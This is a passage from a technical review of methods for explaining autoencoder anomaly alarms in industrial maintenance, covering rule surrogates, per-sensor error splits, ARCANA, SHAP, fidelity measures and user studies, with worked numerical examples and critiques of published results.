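| Duration of the connection | 12.61 | 0.00126 | 12.61 | 99.99% |
| Mean time between packets | 0.063 | 0.00063 | 0.062 | 99% |

Packet size has the highest score only because of its units. It deviates the least relative to its limit. The same would happen on the compressor, where an oil temperature 5 °C above its limit would outrank a motor current 3 A above its limit. Dividing each score by the quantity's standard deviation in normal data would make the scores comparable.

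The tree can also choose the wrong rule if the fault changes the quantity the tree splits on. In this invented example, the tree splits on oil temperature at 0 to separate idling from working under load. The compressor is idling, but its oil has overheated. All values are in standard deviations from the average.

| | Motor current | Pressure | Oil temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal window | −1 | −1 | 2 |
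| Rule for idling | −1.5 to −0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −1.5 to 0 |
| Rule for load | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2.5 |

Because the oil is hot, the window falls under the rule for load. Compared with that rule, the current and the pressure are each 1.5 too low and the oil temperature is as expected, so the explanation includes the two normal quantities and omits the abnormal one.

Li and colleagues describe another search that avoids this. It finds the rule that the window could satisfy with the smallest change, scored as half the total change plus half the number of changed quantities. Ignoring a small safety margin, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 for moving the window into the rule for load and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 for moving it into the rule for idling. The search therefore selects the rule for idling and correctly identifies the oil temperature. They introduce this search to show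 how an anomaly could become normal, but it also seems a better way to choose the rule for the ordinary lookup.

### How one bad sensor affects the others

Even a flawless lookup can lead to a healthy sensor, because an autoencoder can spread one sensor's fault across several reconstructions. Imagine two sensors that measure the same pressure and an autoencoder that compresses their readings, $a$ and $b$, into one number, the average. Its output is that average for both sensors. If the readings are equal, the reconstruction is perfect. If the true value is 0 but the first sensor is faulty and reads 3, the input $(3, 0)$ becomes $(1.5, 1.5)$. Both readings are off by 1.5, so each sensor contributes half the error although only one is faulty. In general, the reconstruction error is

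$$e=\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{b-a}{2}\right)^2\right]=\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

The error depends only on the difference between the sensors' readings, so no condition on a single sensor can describe it. With an alarm threshold of 1, the detector raises an alarm when the readings differ by more than 2. The condition "$a$ above 2.5" covers $(3, 0)$, which is abnormal, but also $(3, 3)$, which the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly.

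Combining conditions on $a$ and $b$ helps, but it takes many rules to cover most cases. If both readings range from 0 to 10, the inputs with $a-b>2$ form a triangle. The largest box that fits inside it is "$a$ above 6 and $b$ below 4", which covers half the triangle. Since $n$ boxes can cover at most $n/(n+1)$ of the triangle, covering 90% takes nine rules, and the opposite case, $b-a>2$, takes another nine. A rule that defines normal readings as both sensors being between 0 and 10 would not help either, because it accepts $(3, 0)$ even though the readings differ by more than 2.

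If the rule learner also receives the difference between the two sensors, the single rule "difference above 2" matches the detector exactly. The compressor's panel pressure and tank pressure would be a natural pair to subtract. The rule still cannot show which sensor is wrong, but the mechanic knows to check both.

More sensors make the faulty one easier to find. If the autoencoder replaces $n$ equivalent readings by their average, the faulty sensor's share of the squared error is $(n-1)/n$. With three sensors, for example, $(3, 0, 0)$ becomes $(1, 1, 1)$. The squared differences are 4, 1 and 1, so the faulty sensor accounts for 67% of the error. With ten sensors, it accounts for 90%.

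The opposite can happen if the autoencoder relies on one sensor to rebuild another. Suppose it copies the first reading to both outputs, so that $(3, 0)$ becomes $(3, 3)$. The first sensor, which is faulty, has no error, and the healthy second sensor has all of it.

### Splitting the error by sensor

The simplest alternative to a rule is to compute each sensor's reconstruction error separately and look up the sensors with the largest errors. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (Holly, Heel and colleagues, 2022) does this with an LSTM autoencoder for a food wholesaler's refrigeration system. Three maintenance experts wrote a table that assigns each of the 34 sensors to a component and a type of failure.

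In one anomaly, sensor 14 accounted for 49% of the error and the next-highest sensor for 12%. In another, sensor 14's share was 32%, but five other sensors on the same component contributed between 8% and 9% each, bringing the component's total to 75%. Adding up the errors for each component can therefore make the result clearer when a fault affects several of its sensors. But this favours components with many sensors, so the totals need to be compared with those from normal operation.

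Holly and colleagues removed highly correlated signals before training. This reduces the spreading described in the two-sensor example, but it also removes the second reading that could have revealed a faulty sensor. They found that the method highlighted the same component throughout the main anomaly, but did not report how often that component was the broken one.

### Searching for the smallest correction

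Instead of asking which sensors the autoencoder rebuilt badly, one can ask which readings would have to change for it to rebuild them well. Roelofs, Lutz and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoder-based anomaly root cause analysis for wind turbines*, introduced a method of this kind called ARCANA. It adds a correction to the input and adjusts it until the autoencoder reconstructs the corrected input well, while keeping the correction small and limited to a few sensors. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) gives the quantity to minimize as

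$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x'-\mathrm{AE}(x')\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the corrected input and $\mathrm{AE}(x')$ is its reconstruction. The first term is half the sum of the squared reconstruction errors. The second adds up the absolute corrections, which favours changing a few sensors over changing many. The sensors with the largest corrections become the explanation.

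If three equivalent sensors read $(3, 0, 0)$, lowering the first reading by 3 removes the whole error, while raising the other two to match it would take a total correction of 6. If $\alpha$ is small enough to make a correction worthwhile, ARCANA identifies only the faulty sensor, whereas that sensor's own error is only 67% of the total.

For two sensors reading $(3, 0)$, ARCANA has no such advantage. Lowering the first by 3, raising the second by 3 and moving each by 1.5 all remove the error and carry the same penalty. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the value used in the district heating work, ARCANA would not correct this input, because a correction then reduces $\mathcal{L}$ only when the readings differ by more than 8.

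When two sensors stop agreeing, a sequence autoencoder can sometimes help identify the abnormal one because it also receives earlier readings. In an industrial example from *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, two signals that normally moved together diverged after one went flat. The explanation replaced the flat signal with the shape it should have had. Combined with knowledge of the machine, this pointed to a broken sensor. *DeepAID*, by Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), applies a similar idea to network security and reports the most important differences between an anomaly and a nearby normal example.

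Roelofs and colleagues tested ARCANA on a wind turbine by adding a steadily growing error to the wind speed readings. Many other sensors also had large reconstruction errors, so the fault was hard to identify from those errors alone, but ARCANA clearly ranked the wind speed sensor first. The test suits the method, which works best when few sensors deviate. A leak that changes the pressure, air flow, motor current and oil temperature together is harder. Roelofs and colleagues also discuss two cases from an offshore wind farm. According to *Explainable Predictive Maintenance: A Survey of Current Methods, Challenges and Opportunities* (2024), ARCANA found sensors relevant to known anomalies even where they did not stand out in the reconstruction error.

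The district heating work applied ARCANA to real faults reported by customers and describes three of them in detail.

| Fault | Quantity that ARCANA ranked first |
|---|---|
| Hot water controller left in night mode | Temperature setting for the hot water circuit |
| Defective pressure regulator | Water flow on the supply side |
| Defective pump that fills the heat storage tank | Temperature at the top of the tank, with 55% of the total correction |

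Only the first result points directly to the fault. In the third case, the pump delivered too little hot water, so the tank cooled. The controller responded by opening a valve wider, and the valve's setting came second with 15%. Both readings were correct, and the tank and valve were working. An engineer who knows the system can trace the cold tank back to the pump, but a table that matches each sensor to its own component would point to the tank. Similarly, in the February alarm in Porto, a burst pipe showed up in the compressor's readings.

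### Comparing rules with Shapley values

SHAP, the most common alternative to rules, is based on Shapley values. A sensor's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its actual reading replaces a background reading taken from normal data. The average covers every order in which one could replace the sensors' readings. In the two-sensor example, with the input $(3, 0)$ and a normal background of $(c, c)$, the values are

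$$\phi_a=\frac{9-3c}{4},\qquad \phi_b=\frac{3c}{4}$$

The two sensors' shares always add up to 2.25, the reconstruction error. The first sensor's share is the full error if the background is $(0, 0)$, the second's is if it is $(3, 3)$, and the shares are equal if it is $(1.5, 1.5)$. All three backgrounds are normal, but the choice among them determines which sensor the error is attributed to. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a search for neighbouring data in a compressed representation, and tests its method on several detectors, including autoencoders and LSTMs.

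Shapley values can help when the autoencoder rebuilds one sensor from others. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) separates the features with high errors from those that explain the errors. In one of its artificial datasets, the fifth feature is the sum of the first two, and the autoencoder rebuilds it from them. An anomaly has a high error on the fifth feature, and the correct explanation is the first two features. Roelofs and colleagues object that explaining each feature's error separately does not explain the alarm as a whole, and that many features may have large errors at once. Like Jakobs and colleagues, they also object to the assumption that the features are independent.

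Gama and colleagues compare a Shapley diagram with the rule for the March air leak. The diagram gives a positive or negative contribution for many features, while the rule has one condition, "B1_H1 above 1.5". The rule is easier to read, but a short explanation can still be wrong, and they did not test whether mechanics find the right part more often with it.

Queiroz's comparison on MetroPT2 shows how much the two methods can disagree about the same minute of data.

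| Failure | Sensor with the highest SHAP values | Sensors in the matching rules |
|---|---|---|
| Air leak | DV pressure | TP3, flowmeter, motor current |
| Oil leak | H1 | Oil temperature, flowmeter |

For each failure, the sensor that SHAP ranked highest appears in none of the rules. During the oil leak, SHAP ranked the flowmeter low although its readings had risen sharply. Yet Jakobs and colleagues could later separate both leaks from normal operation using only the flowmeter. Queiroz acknowledges that he lacked the domain knowledge to judge how well SHAP or the rules explained the failures. He recommends SHAP for readers with strong analytical skills and rules for everyone else.

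The SHAP results need some caution. Queiroz had limited computing power and prepared the explainer with only 40 minutes of data. Some average SHAP values during the air leak were close to 500, while the reconstruction error was about 36. SHAP values should add up to the difference between the output and its average on the background data, so either large positive and negative values cancelled out or SHAP was applied to something other than the reconstruction error.

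### How often the right sensor comes first

Most of this evidence consists of selected cases, but Klein, Malburg and Bergmann (2025) report success rates in *Combining informed data-driven anomaly detection with knowledge graphs for root cause analysis*. They deliberately introduced faults in a model factory with 61 data streams from sensors and actuators, and asked experts which streams should reveal each fault.

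Their best method compares an abnormal window with similar normal ones and ranks the streams by their contribution to the difference. For 25% of the anomalies it detected correctly, the top-ranked stream was one the experts had listed. If each fault had only one relevant stream, guessing would succeed 1.6% of the time. The method also did better than ranking streams by an autoencoder's reconstruction error. However, the two methods used different detectors and the autoencoder missed about 90% of the anomalies, so the difference in results may not be due to the rankings alone.

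Klein and colleagues then used a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between sensors, components and faults, to identify the affected component from the streams. It works like a more detailed parts table that can link one sensor to several possible faults. It also records when each fault is possible, so the search can exclude a component that was not operating at the time. Adding such constraints halved the number of wrong suggestions in most cases. If an alarm on the compressor came while the tanks were emptying, a similar check could exclude faults that occur only while they are filling.

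With these constraints, the search found the right component for about 60% of the detected anomalies and suggested an average of 2.3 components for each one it got right. Searching the 15 components at random would take about 7.5 attempts. Even when the search received exactly the streams that the experts had listed, it needed an average of 1.4 suggestions, because some sensors respond to faults in more than one component.

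## Measuring how faithful the rules are to the autoencoder

A rule can lead a mechanic to the right sensor by luck, so its fidelity to the autoencoder needs a separate check. Papers on rule extraction usually report fidelity as the share of test examples on which the rules and the detector agree, but this figure alone is nearly useless when alarms are rare.

### Four rule sets, one detector

Suppose the detector labels 100 of 10,000 windows as alarms. A rule set covers $a$ of the alarms and $b$ of the 9,900 ordinary windows, and it labels every window it covers as an alarm. Then

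$$\text{agreement}=\frac{a+9{,}900-b}{10{,}000},\qquad \text{share of alarms covered}=\frac{a}{100}$$

and the share of covered windows that are alarms is $a/(a+b)$.

Rules can also predict the reconstruction error itself. Suppose the error is 3.5 for every alarm and 0.2 for every ordinary window, and the alarm threshold is 1.0. Each rule set predicts one average error for the windows it covers and another for the rest. For the last row of the table, suppose small random changes to the readings push 5, 30 and 100 windows across the limits of the narrow, medium and wide rules, respectively.

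| | Never fires | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms covered | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Ordinary windows covered | 0 | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| Agreement on labels | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Share of alarms covered | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of covered windows that are alarms | None covered | 100% | 67% | 20% |
| RMSE of the predicted error, all windows | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
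| RMSE of the predicted error, alarms only | 3.27 | 2.93 | 1.77 | 2.64 |
| Labels that survive a small change | 100% | 99.95% | 99.7% | 99.0% |

The rule set that never fires agrees with the detector 99% of the time. That is three percentage points more than the wide set, which covers every alarm, and only 0.4 points less than the medium set.

The empty rule set scores 0% on the share of alarms covered, but a rule that covered all 10,000 windows would score 100%. The share of covered windows that are alarms is also not enough by itself, because a rule that covers one alarm and nothing else scores 100%. An engineer therefore needs both figures. Combining them into an F1 score doesn't distinguish the narrow set from the wide one, because both get 0.33, although the narrow set leaves 80 alarms unexplained and the wide set also covers 400 harmless windows.

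Averaging also keeps the wide rule from raising any alarms. The rule covers all 100, but its predicted error is 0.86, which is below the threshold. Anyone who reports how many alarms a rule set finds should therefore state whether "finds" means that a rule covers the window or that the rule's predicted error exceeds the threshold.

### Small changes and repeated runs

Li and colleagues also measure robustness, which they define as the surrogate's ability to keep the same prediction as the original model when the input changes slightly. An explanation that changes with sensor noise is hard to act on, so a low score is a warning sign. A high score means little, because an empty rule set never fires, however the readings change.

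The formula matters too. Barbado and colleagues reproduce one from earlier work that averages the change in output over $N$ examples:

$$\text{Robustness}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x_n)-f(x_n+\delta)\bigr]$$

The formula as printed has no absolute value, so if 50 windows switch from "normal" to "alarm" and 50 switch the other way, the changes cancel out and the result is the same as if none had switched.

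Stability between runs has to be measured separately. An engineer can learn the rules twice, from different stretches of data or in a different order, and compare the windows they cover. If the first run covers 120 windows, the second covers 110, and 75 are common to both, the overlap is 75 / (120 + 110 − 75), or 48%. Both runs could still agree with the detector on more than 99% of windows.

The comparison should also include the sensors that the rules name. Jakobs and colleagues' two rules for the June air leak, one about air flow and one about oil temperature, matched each other's labels on every window, but a mechanic following them would look in different places. Naming the same sensors over time doesn't prove that rules are faithful either. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) points out that an explanation can list the same features month after month even if they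 have little influence on the detector's output.

### A published surrogate that detects nothing

When Li and colleagues compared methods on the CIC-IoT network traffic, Barbado and colleagues' boxes behaved like the empty rule set. They accepted every normal connection and detected no attacks, yet agreed with the autoencoder on 88.9% of connections. Because the boxes accepted everything, the autoencoder must have flagged the remaining 11.1%.

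This doesn't fit the paper's statement that attacks make up 41.49% of the dataset. A random split should leave about that share in the test set, and an autoencoder that flagged only 11.1% of the test set would then detect at most 27% of the attacks. Yet its scores separate attacks from normal traffic well, with an AUC of 0.9756 (the probability that a random attack scores as more abnormal than a random normal connection). A very high threshold could explain both the low detection rate and the high AUC, but a simpler explanation is that the test set contained a smaller share of attacks. Nearly all the detection rates for CIC-IoT are fractions with a denominator of 202, such as 165/202 = 0.8168, and the fidelities for the autoencoder are all multiples of 1/2,000. The test set therefore seems to have held 2,000 connections, of which 202, or 10.1%, were attacks.

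Fidelity depends largely on the mix of examples. If 41.49% of the connections had been attacks and the autoencoder had flagged exactly those, the same boxes would have had a fidelity of 58.5%.

The reconstructed counts also yield two measures that the paper doesn't report. The paper's true positive and true negative rates compare each surrogate with the attack labels, not with the autoencoder. If a surrogate flags $R$ connections, the autoencoder flags $D$, and they disagree on $m$, then they have $(R+D-m)/2$ flagged connections in common. For Ano2Rule, $R$ is 295, $D$ is 222 and $m$ is 147, so they have 185 in common.

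| Surrogate of the autoencoder | Agreement | Share of the autoencoder's alarms it flags | Share of its flags that are autoencoder alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbado and colleagues' boxes | 88.9% | 0% | No flags |
| Decision tree trained on sampled inputs | 89.8% | 12% | 74% |
| Combined LIME explanations | 10.2% | 95% | 11% |
| Ano2Rule | 92.7% | 83% | 63% |

Agreement with the autoencoder differs by less than four percentage points between a surrogate that misses every alarm and one that reproduces 83% of them. Even with Ano2Rule, the autoencoder accepted more than a third of the flagged connections.

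The robustness scores in the same comparison are puzzling. The boxes score 0.00, while a surrogate made by knowledge distillation (training a simpler model on the detector's outputs) scores 0.999. Both accept almost every connection, so their scores should be similar under any reading of the definition of robustness.

### The Metro do Porto rules against their own threshold

Gama and colleagues describe their rule set as an interpretable model of the autoencoder's behaviour. For the three alarms they explain, the paper gives both the autoencoder's error and the rules' prediction of it, so the two can be compared. The alarm threshold was 2.57.

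| Alarm in 2022 | Autoencoder's error | Rules' prediction | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 3.83 | 1.63 | 2.20 |
| 22 March | 2.82 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| 30 May | 2.744 | 1.61 | 1.13 |

The surrogate alone would have raised none of the three alarms. These may even be favourable examples, since the paper's weighted error suggests that the surrogate is typically off by about 3.1 on such cycles.

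The cause is probably the same as for the wide rule above. Suppose the ordinary cycles that a rule covers have an average error of 0.5 and the abnormal ones 3.0. If the rule predicts 1.6, abnormal cycles made up 44% of its training examples. If over-sampling included each abnormal cycle five times, they make up only about 14% of the cycles the rule covers.

Such a rule can still be useful to an engineer. If 1% of all cycles are abnormal but 14% of those that meet the rule are, abnormal cycles are fourteen times as common as usual under the rule's conditions, which is a good reason to check its sensors first. But the rule can't explain why this cycle set off an alarm when the other 86% did not. The engineer needs to see both the autoencoder's 2.82 and the rule's 1.52, because the gap between them is the part of the error that the rule fails to predict.

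It is also hard to tell which rules were in use. The paper's results table reports six rules, but the printed rules are numbered up to 11, and the text assigns rules 0 to 9 to air leaks, which implies at least twelve rules at some point. Rule 0 at the February alarm has different conditions from Rule 0 in the list. Rule 11 has the same conditions in both places but predicts 1.61 at the alarm and 1.75 in the list. The sample numbers are also out of order, with 9167 in March and 9049 in May, so the examples may come from separate runs.

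A rule set that keeps learning will change, so some of these differences are to be expected. But a fidelity figure for the final list doesn't apply to the rule a mechanic saw in February. The software would have to save each rule as it stood when the alarm went off, along with its prediction.

### Faithful to the detector, wrong about the machine

None of these measures shows whether an alarm was justified. Suppose that 60 of the 100 alarms in the first table occurred during real faults, 40 were false, and the detector missed another 30 windows with faults. A surrogate with 100% fidelity would copy all 40 false alarms and miss the same 30 windows. A rule that covered exactly the 90 windows with faults would be right about every window, but its fidelity would be 99.3% because it would disagree with the detector on 70 of them.

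Engineers should therefore report the two comparisons separately, as Fu and colleagues do. They tested Trustee, a method that turns a detector's decisions into a decision tree. On CIC-IDS2017, the tree flagged 99.81% of the attacks but agreed with the autoencoder on only 50.71% of connections, largely because it also flagged most of the normal traffic. Someone who saw only the detection rate would have thought the tree copied the autoencoder very well.

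In Porto, the engineering and maintenance teams compared the alarms and their explanations with the maintenance reports. According to Gama and colleagues, the model detected every failure that took the train out of service. It also reported many episodes of unusual behaviour that did not interrupt service. The comparison is evidence of how well the alarms match the machine's condition, but it does not measure how closely the rules follow the autoencoder.

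A rule could match the autoencoder's sensor-by-sensor errors perfectly and still lead to the wrong part, because those errors may not show which part failed. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused disk, server and software failures in a storage system, recorded 171 quantities every minute, and labelled those that belonged to the failed components. Three of the best detectors, one of them based on reconstruction, ranked the labelled quantities hardly better than chance.

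#### Blind spots that a perfect surrogate copies

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show why autoencoders sometimes rebuild abnormal data well. The argument is simplest for a linear autoencoder, which keeps $d$ directions in the data and discards the rest. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, at right angles and of length one, the reconstruction of an input $x$ is $xVV^T$. Now take any input that is a mixture of the kept directions, $x=cV^T$. Because $V^TV$ is the identity matrix,

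$$xVV^T=cV^TVV^T=cV^T=x$$

The reconstruction is perfect however large $c$ is. Suppose the panel and tank pressures always match in normal operation and stay between 8 and 10 bar. An autoencoder that has learned only that they match will reconstruct a reading of 30 bar on both sensors without error.

Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can behave in the same way. Beyond the edge of the training data, no further units switch on or off, so the network acts like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched for inputs it reconstructed well. They found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. Whether such failures occurred varied with the random starting values and even from one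 round of training to the next.

These experiments used tabular data and images, so they do not show how often a sequence autoencoder fails this way. An LSTM computes its output from an internal state passed through functions that level off, so it probably cannot reproduce arbitrarily large readings. But Bouman and Heskes also found low errors in the gap between two groups of normal data, even in networks whose units level off. A compressor that both idles and runs under load has at least one such gap.

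Test data will rarely reveal a blind spot, because they have to include a window of that kind. A surrogate could have perfect fidelity on every recorded window and also copy the blind spot. A rule that limits the pressure to 11 bar would catch the reading of 30 bar, but this would count as a mistake in the fidelity score. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for blind spots directly, by decoding points from the network's compressed representation and looking for implausible outputs that the network rebuilds well.

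An autoencoder can also be too sensitive. In *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection in Industry 5.0* (2025), the precision of a convolutional autoencoder fell sharply when the test data contained added noise or when an anomaly affected only some of the sensors.

### Changing the sensors in the rule

A rule can match the detector's labels without using the sensors that the detector used, as the oil temperature rule probably did. An engineer can check for this by changing the readings. If the air flow caused the alarm, replacing the abnormal flow reading with a normal one should reduce the reconstruction error.

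*Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, from the truck maker Scania, presents a method that selects the sensors with persistently high errors and adjusts only their readings. The paper reports how often the autoencoder then accepts the window, in tests on a pump test rig with eight signals and on a truck with eleven.

| What the method changes | Share of signals changed, pump rig | Accepted afterwards, pump rig | Share of signals changed, truck | Accepted afterwards, truck |
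|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected sensors | 16% | 67% | 17% | 99% |
| Any sensors | 100% | 72% | 99% | 93% |
| Everything, replaced by the reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The number of changed sensors has to be reported with the result because, as the last row shows, replacing the whole window passes every time but identifies no sensor.

In the pump data, changing the selected sensors worked for 68% of both true alarms (1,885 of 2,788) and false ones (1,068 of 1,573). The test can show which sensors the detector responded to, but passing it is not evidence that the machine has a fault.

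Instead of asking whether the alarm disappears, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, measure how far the error falls. They monitored an industrial wood planer by its sound. They replace the highlighted parts of a recording with the autoencoder's own reconstruction, run the result through the network again, and compute

$$FF=\max\left(1-\frac{e_{\text{after}}}{e_{\text{before}}},\,0\right)$$

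If the error falls from 3.75 to 0.75, the score is 0.8. Explanations were more faithful for an autoencoder trained to fill in hidden patches of its input. Its detection was slightly worse, with an average AUC of 0.864 against 0.885, but the difference was well within the variation between training runs.

The error map, which highlights the places with the largest reconstruction errors, scored highest. This is partly built into the test, because replacing those places with their reconstructions removes the largest errors. The formula turns every negative result into zero, so it can't distinguish a change that had no effect from one that increased the error. The score also can't always identify the faulty sensor. In the earlier example of two sensors reading 3 and 0, replacing either one with its reconstruction of 1.5 gives the same score, 0.75.

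*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes a related test for machine sounds, which alters one frequency band at a time. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation looks to a person. A maintenance expert who approves of a rule is judging its plausibility.

Rules that predict a number allow a stricter comparison. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out an infidelity measure, which is the average squared gap between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs. The measure was designed for explanations that give each input a weight, but the same idea applies to rules. Suppose a rule set predicts that lowering the air flow will reduce the error from 3.1 to 0.2, but the autoencoder's error falls only from 3.0 to 2.6. The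 rules nearly match the error before the change but overestimate the effect of lowering the air flow. The predicted drop is 2.9 and the actual drop is 0.4, so the squared gap is 6.25.

Like probing, all such tests can create unrealistic inputs, a weakness that *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) also describes. If an engineer lowers the air flow during a leak but leaves the motor running hard, the window may become more unusual, and the reconstruction error may rise even though the air flow caused the alarm.

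### A test for the compressor rules

No published study appears to have combined these checks for rules learned from a sequence autoencoder. For the Porto compressor, the whole test would need only recorded data and a saved copy of the detector.

The engineer should hold out whole failures rather than random windows. Neighbouring windows overlap, so a random split would put near-copies of the training windows in the test set. With three failures, the engineer can learn the rules from two, test them on the third, and repeat until each failure has been held out once. Counting windows also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a hundred overlapping windows from a single leak are closer to one observation than to a hundred. Even with 10 independent alarms, if a rule covers 8 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its coverage runs from about 44% to 97%.

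The labels should come from the same version of the detector that the rules describe and be taken before smoothing. Suppose a leak causes 20 abnormal windows in a row, and a rule covers exactly those. With Jakobs and colleagues' filter, the alarm starts at the fifth window and lasts for four windows after the leak ends. Only 16 of the rule's 20 windows then overlap with the 20 alarm windows, so its recall and precision are both 80%, even though it follows the reconstruction error perfectly.

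The report should give the number of rules and the number of conditions alongside the share of alarms covered and the share of covered windows that are alarms, because a learner can reach perfect fidelity on the training data by writing one rule per training alarm. Barbado and colleagues do not measure fidelity for their pure rules because these match the detector's training labels by construction. The report should also list the quantities the rules test. Risca and colleagues learn one of their two rule sets from the scores of the individual detectors in their ensemble. Such rules could follow the combined score closely, but a condition on a detector's score doesn't show a mechanic which sensor to check.

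To test whether the detector responded to the sensors in a rule, the engineer can take each held-out alarm and replace those sensors' entire series, not just the maximum or mean, with readings from a normal window at the same stage of the compressor's work. The engineer then does the same with an equal number of sensors that are not in the rule. If the reconstruction error falls from 3.0 to 0.8 for the rule's sensors but only to 2.7 on average for the others, the detector was responding to the rule's sensors. If it falls to 0.9 for the others too, the rule's sensors explain the alarms little better than the others do.

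This checks whether the alarm depended on those sensors. An if-then rule implies the converse, that its conditions are enough to produce a high error. To test that, the engineer should also copy the abnormal readings into normal windows and see whether the error rises above the threshold. Almost any mismatch between sensors can raise an autoencoder's error, so this test needs the same comparison with other sensors.

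The results apply only to the detector that produced them. Ozechi tested this on card transactions with an isolation forest, which looks for examples that a few random splits can separate from the rest. He replaced the five most important features in each explanation with their typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. Replacing the features from the old detector's explanations still changed a retrained detector's score substantially, but the old explanations were consistently less faithful than new ones. Since Gama and colleagues keep retraining their autoencoder, the Porto rules would need a new test after each retraining.

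## How engineers use and correct the rules

Gama and colleagues argue that a predictive maintenance system's success depends more on what staff do after an alarm than on how accurate the alarm is. By that standard, the best test of a rule is whether a mechanic who reads it finds the broken part sooner. Nobody appears to have published such a test of rules learned from an autoencoder. The available evidence comes from people's opinions of explanations and from one factory where experts rewrote the rules.

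### The review in Porto

The Porto engineering and maintenance teams reviewed the alarms and explanations and confirmed the detections described in the last section. They also concluded that the system helped them understand behaviour of the air production unit that its manufacturer had not described, and that the unit often behaved in unexpected, "non-normal" ways.

The conclusion about unexpected behaviour depends only on the alarms, so an autoencoder without rules could have led to it. The rules may have helped engineers understand the unit better, but they would probably have learned something about the compressor anyway by studying the data around each alarm. Finding out what the rules added would have required some of the staff to work without them, and Gama and colleagues describe no such comparison. They also don't report how many people took part, how many alarms they reviewed or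 how often they disagreed with an explanation.

The teams also had the repair reports, whereas a mechanic on the day of an alarm has only the rule. Gama and colleagues acknowledge that such rules mainly suit people with a computer science background, and they leave translating them into ordinary language for future work.

### Which explanations users prefer

Feng surveyed 30 people who regularly use anomaly detection at work, for machine maintenance, process monitoring or network security. Feng showed them several explanations of one abnormal water tank reading, in which the level was 11.1, the pump was running and the outlet valve was closed, and asked them to rank the explanations by usefulness and give a reason for their first choice.

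| Form of explanation | What it tells the user about the tank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Association rule | With the level above 10 and the pump on, the valve should be open | 1.4 |
| Anchors rule | Level above 10, pump on and valve closed together mean an anomaly | 2.3 |
| LIME | Four conditions, each with a weight for or against an anomaly | 3.8 |
| SHAP | Four sensors, each with a weight for or against an anomaly | 4.1 |
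| Sensor weights | Four sensors, each with a weight | 4.1 |
| Sensor list | Three abnormal sensors | 5.3 |

Of the 30 users, 24 ranked the association rule first, and the other six ranked it about third, judging by the average. Users liked the rule format and the concrete information about the suspect sensor.

Most rules learned from autoencoders have the same form as the Anchors rule, so the reader has to work out which of the three readings is wrong.

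The survey measured only preference. Feng asked how useful each explanation would be, assuming it was accurate, and did not ask anyone to diagnose a fault. The survey's single example also suits association rules, because only one valve is in the wrong position. A leak that disturbs four sensors at once might have produced a different ranking.

In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues studied alarms from an autoencoder at a 900-megawatt unit of the Boxberg power plant in Germany. In September 2023 they demonstrated a dashboard to operators on a training day, then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people with 40 years at the plant. They rated each part of the dashboard from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful).

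All five gave their highest rating to a ring chart of each sensor's share of the reconstruction error, which would help them decide where to send a colleague to look. Most also gave their highest rating to a plot of the actual readings against the autoencoder's reconstruction, because that comparison is laborious on their existing screens. The dashboard also showed similar past anomalies and related entries from the alarm log. It contained no learned rules, so the study can't show whether rules would have done better.

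The favourite chart splits the error by sensor, which can wrongly implicate a healthy sensor, as in the earlier example of two pressure sensors. Operators who rate a demonstration have little chance to notice this. They did notice that the chart labelled sensors with equipment codes that a new field operator might not recognize. After the interviews, Dix and colleagues added a short text summary and a tool to decode the names, so the ratings don't cover either addition.

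In both studies, people judged how useful an explanation looked. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a stronger design, though for defects in images of products. Its 32 participants gave 582 responses, each judging whether the software's prediction was correct and how helpful its explanation was, without seeing the true answer. An explanation counted as misleading if a participant found it helpful but reached the wrong verdict. This happened in 3.1% of responses for the paper's own method and in 11.7% and 18.4% for two rival methods. Participants found one of the rivals slightly more helpful than the paper's method, so a survey of preferences would have favoured that rival.

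Metro do Porto could run a similar test with recorded alarms. Some mechanics would see a rule and others a sensor chart, and all would name the part they would check first. If mechanics named the right part 40% of the time with the chart and 60% with the rule, the test would need roughly 100 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more answers if each mechanic answered several questions, because answers from the same person are not independent.

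### Two rules for a weaving loom

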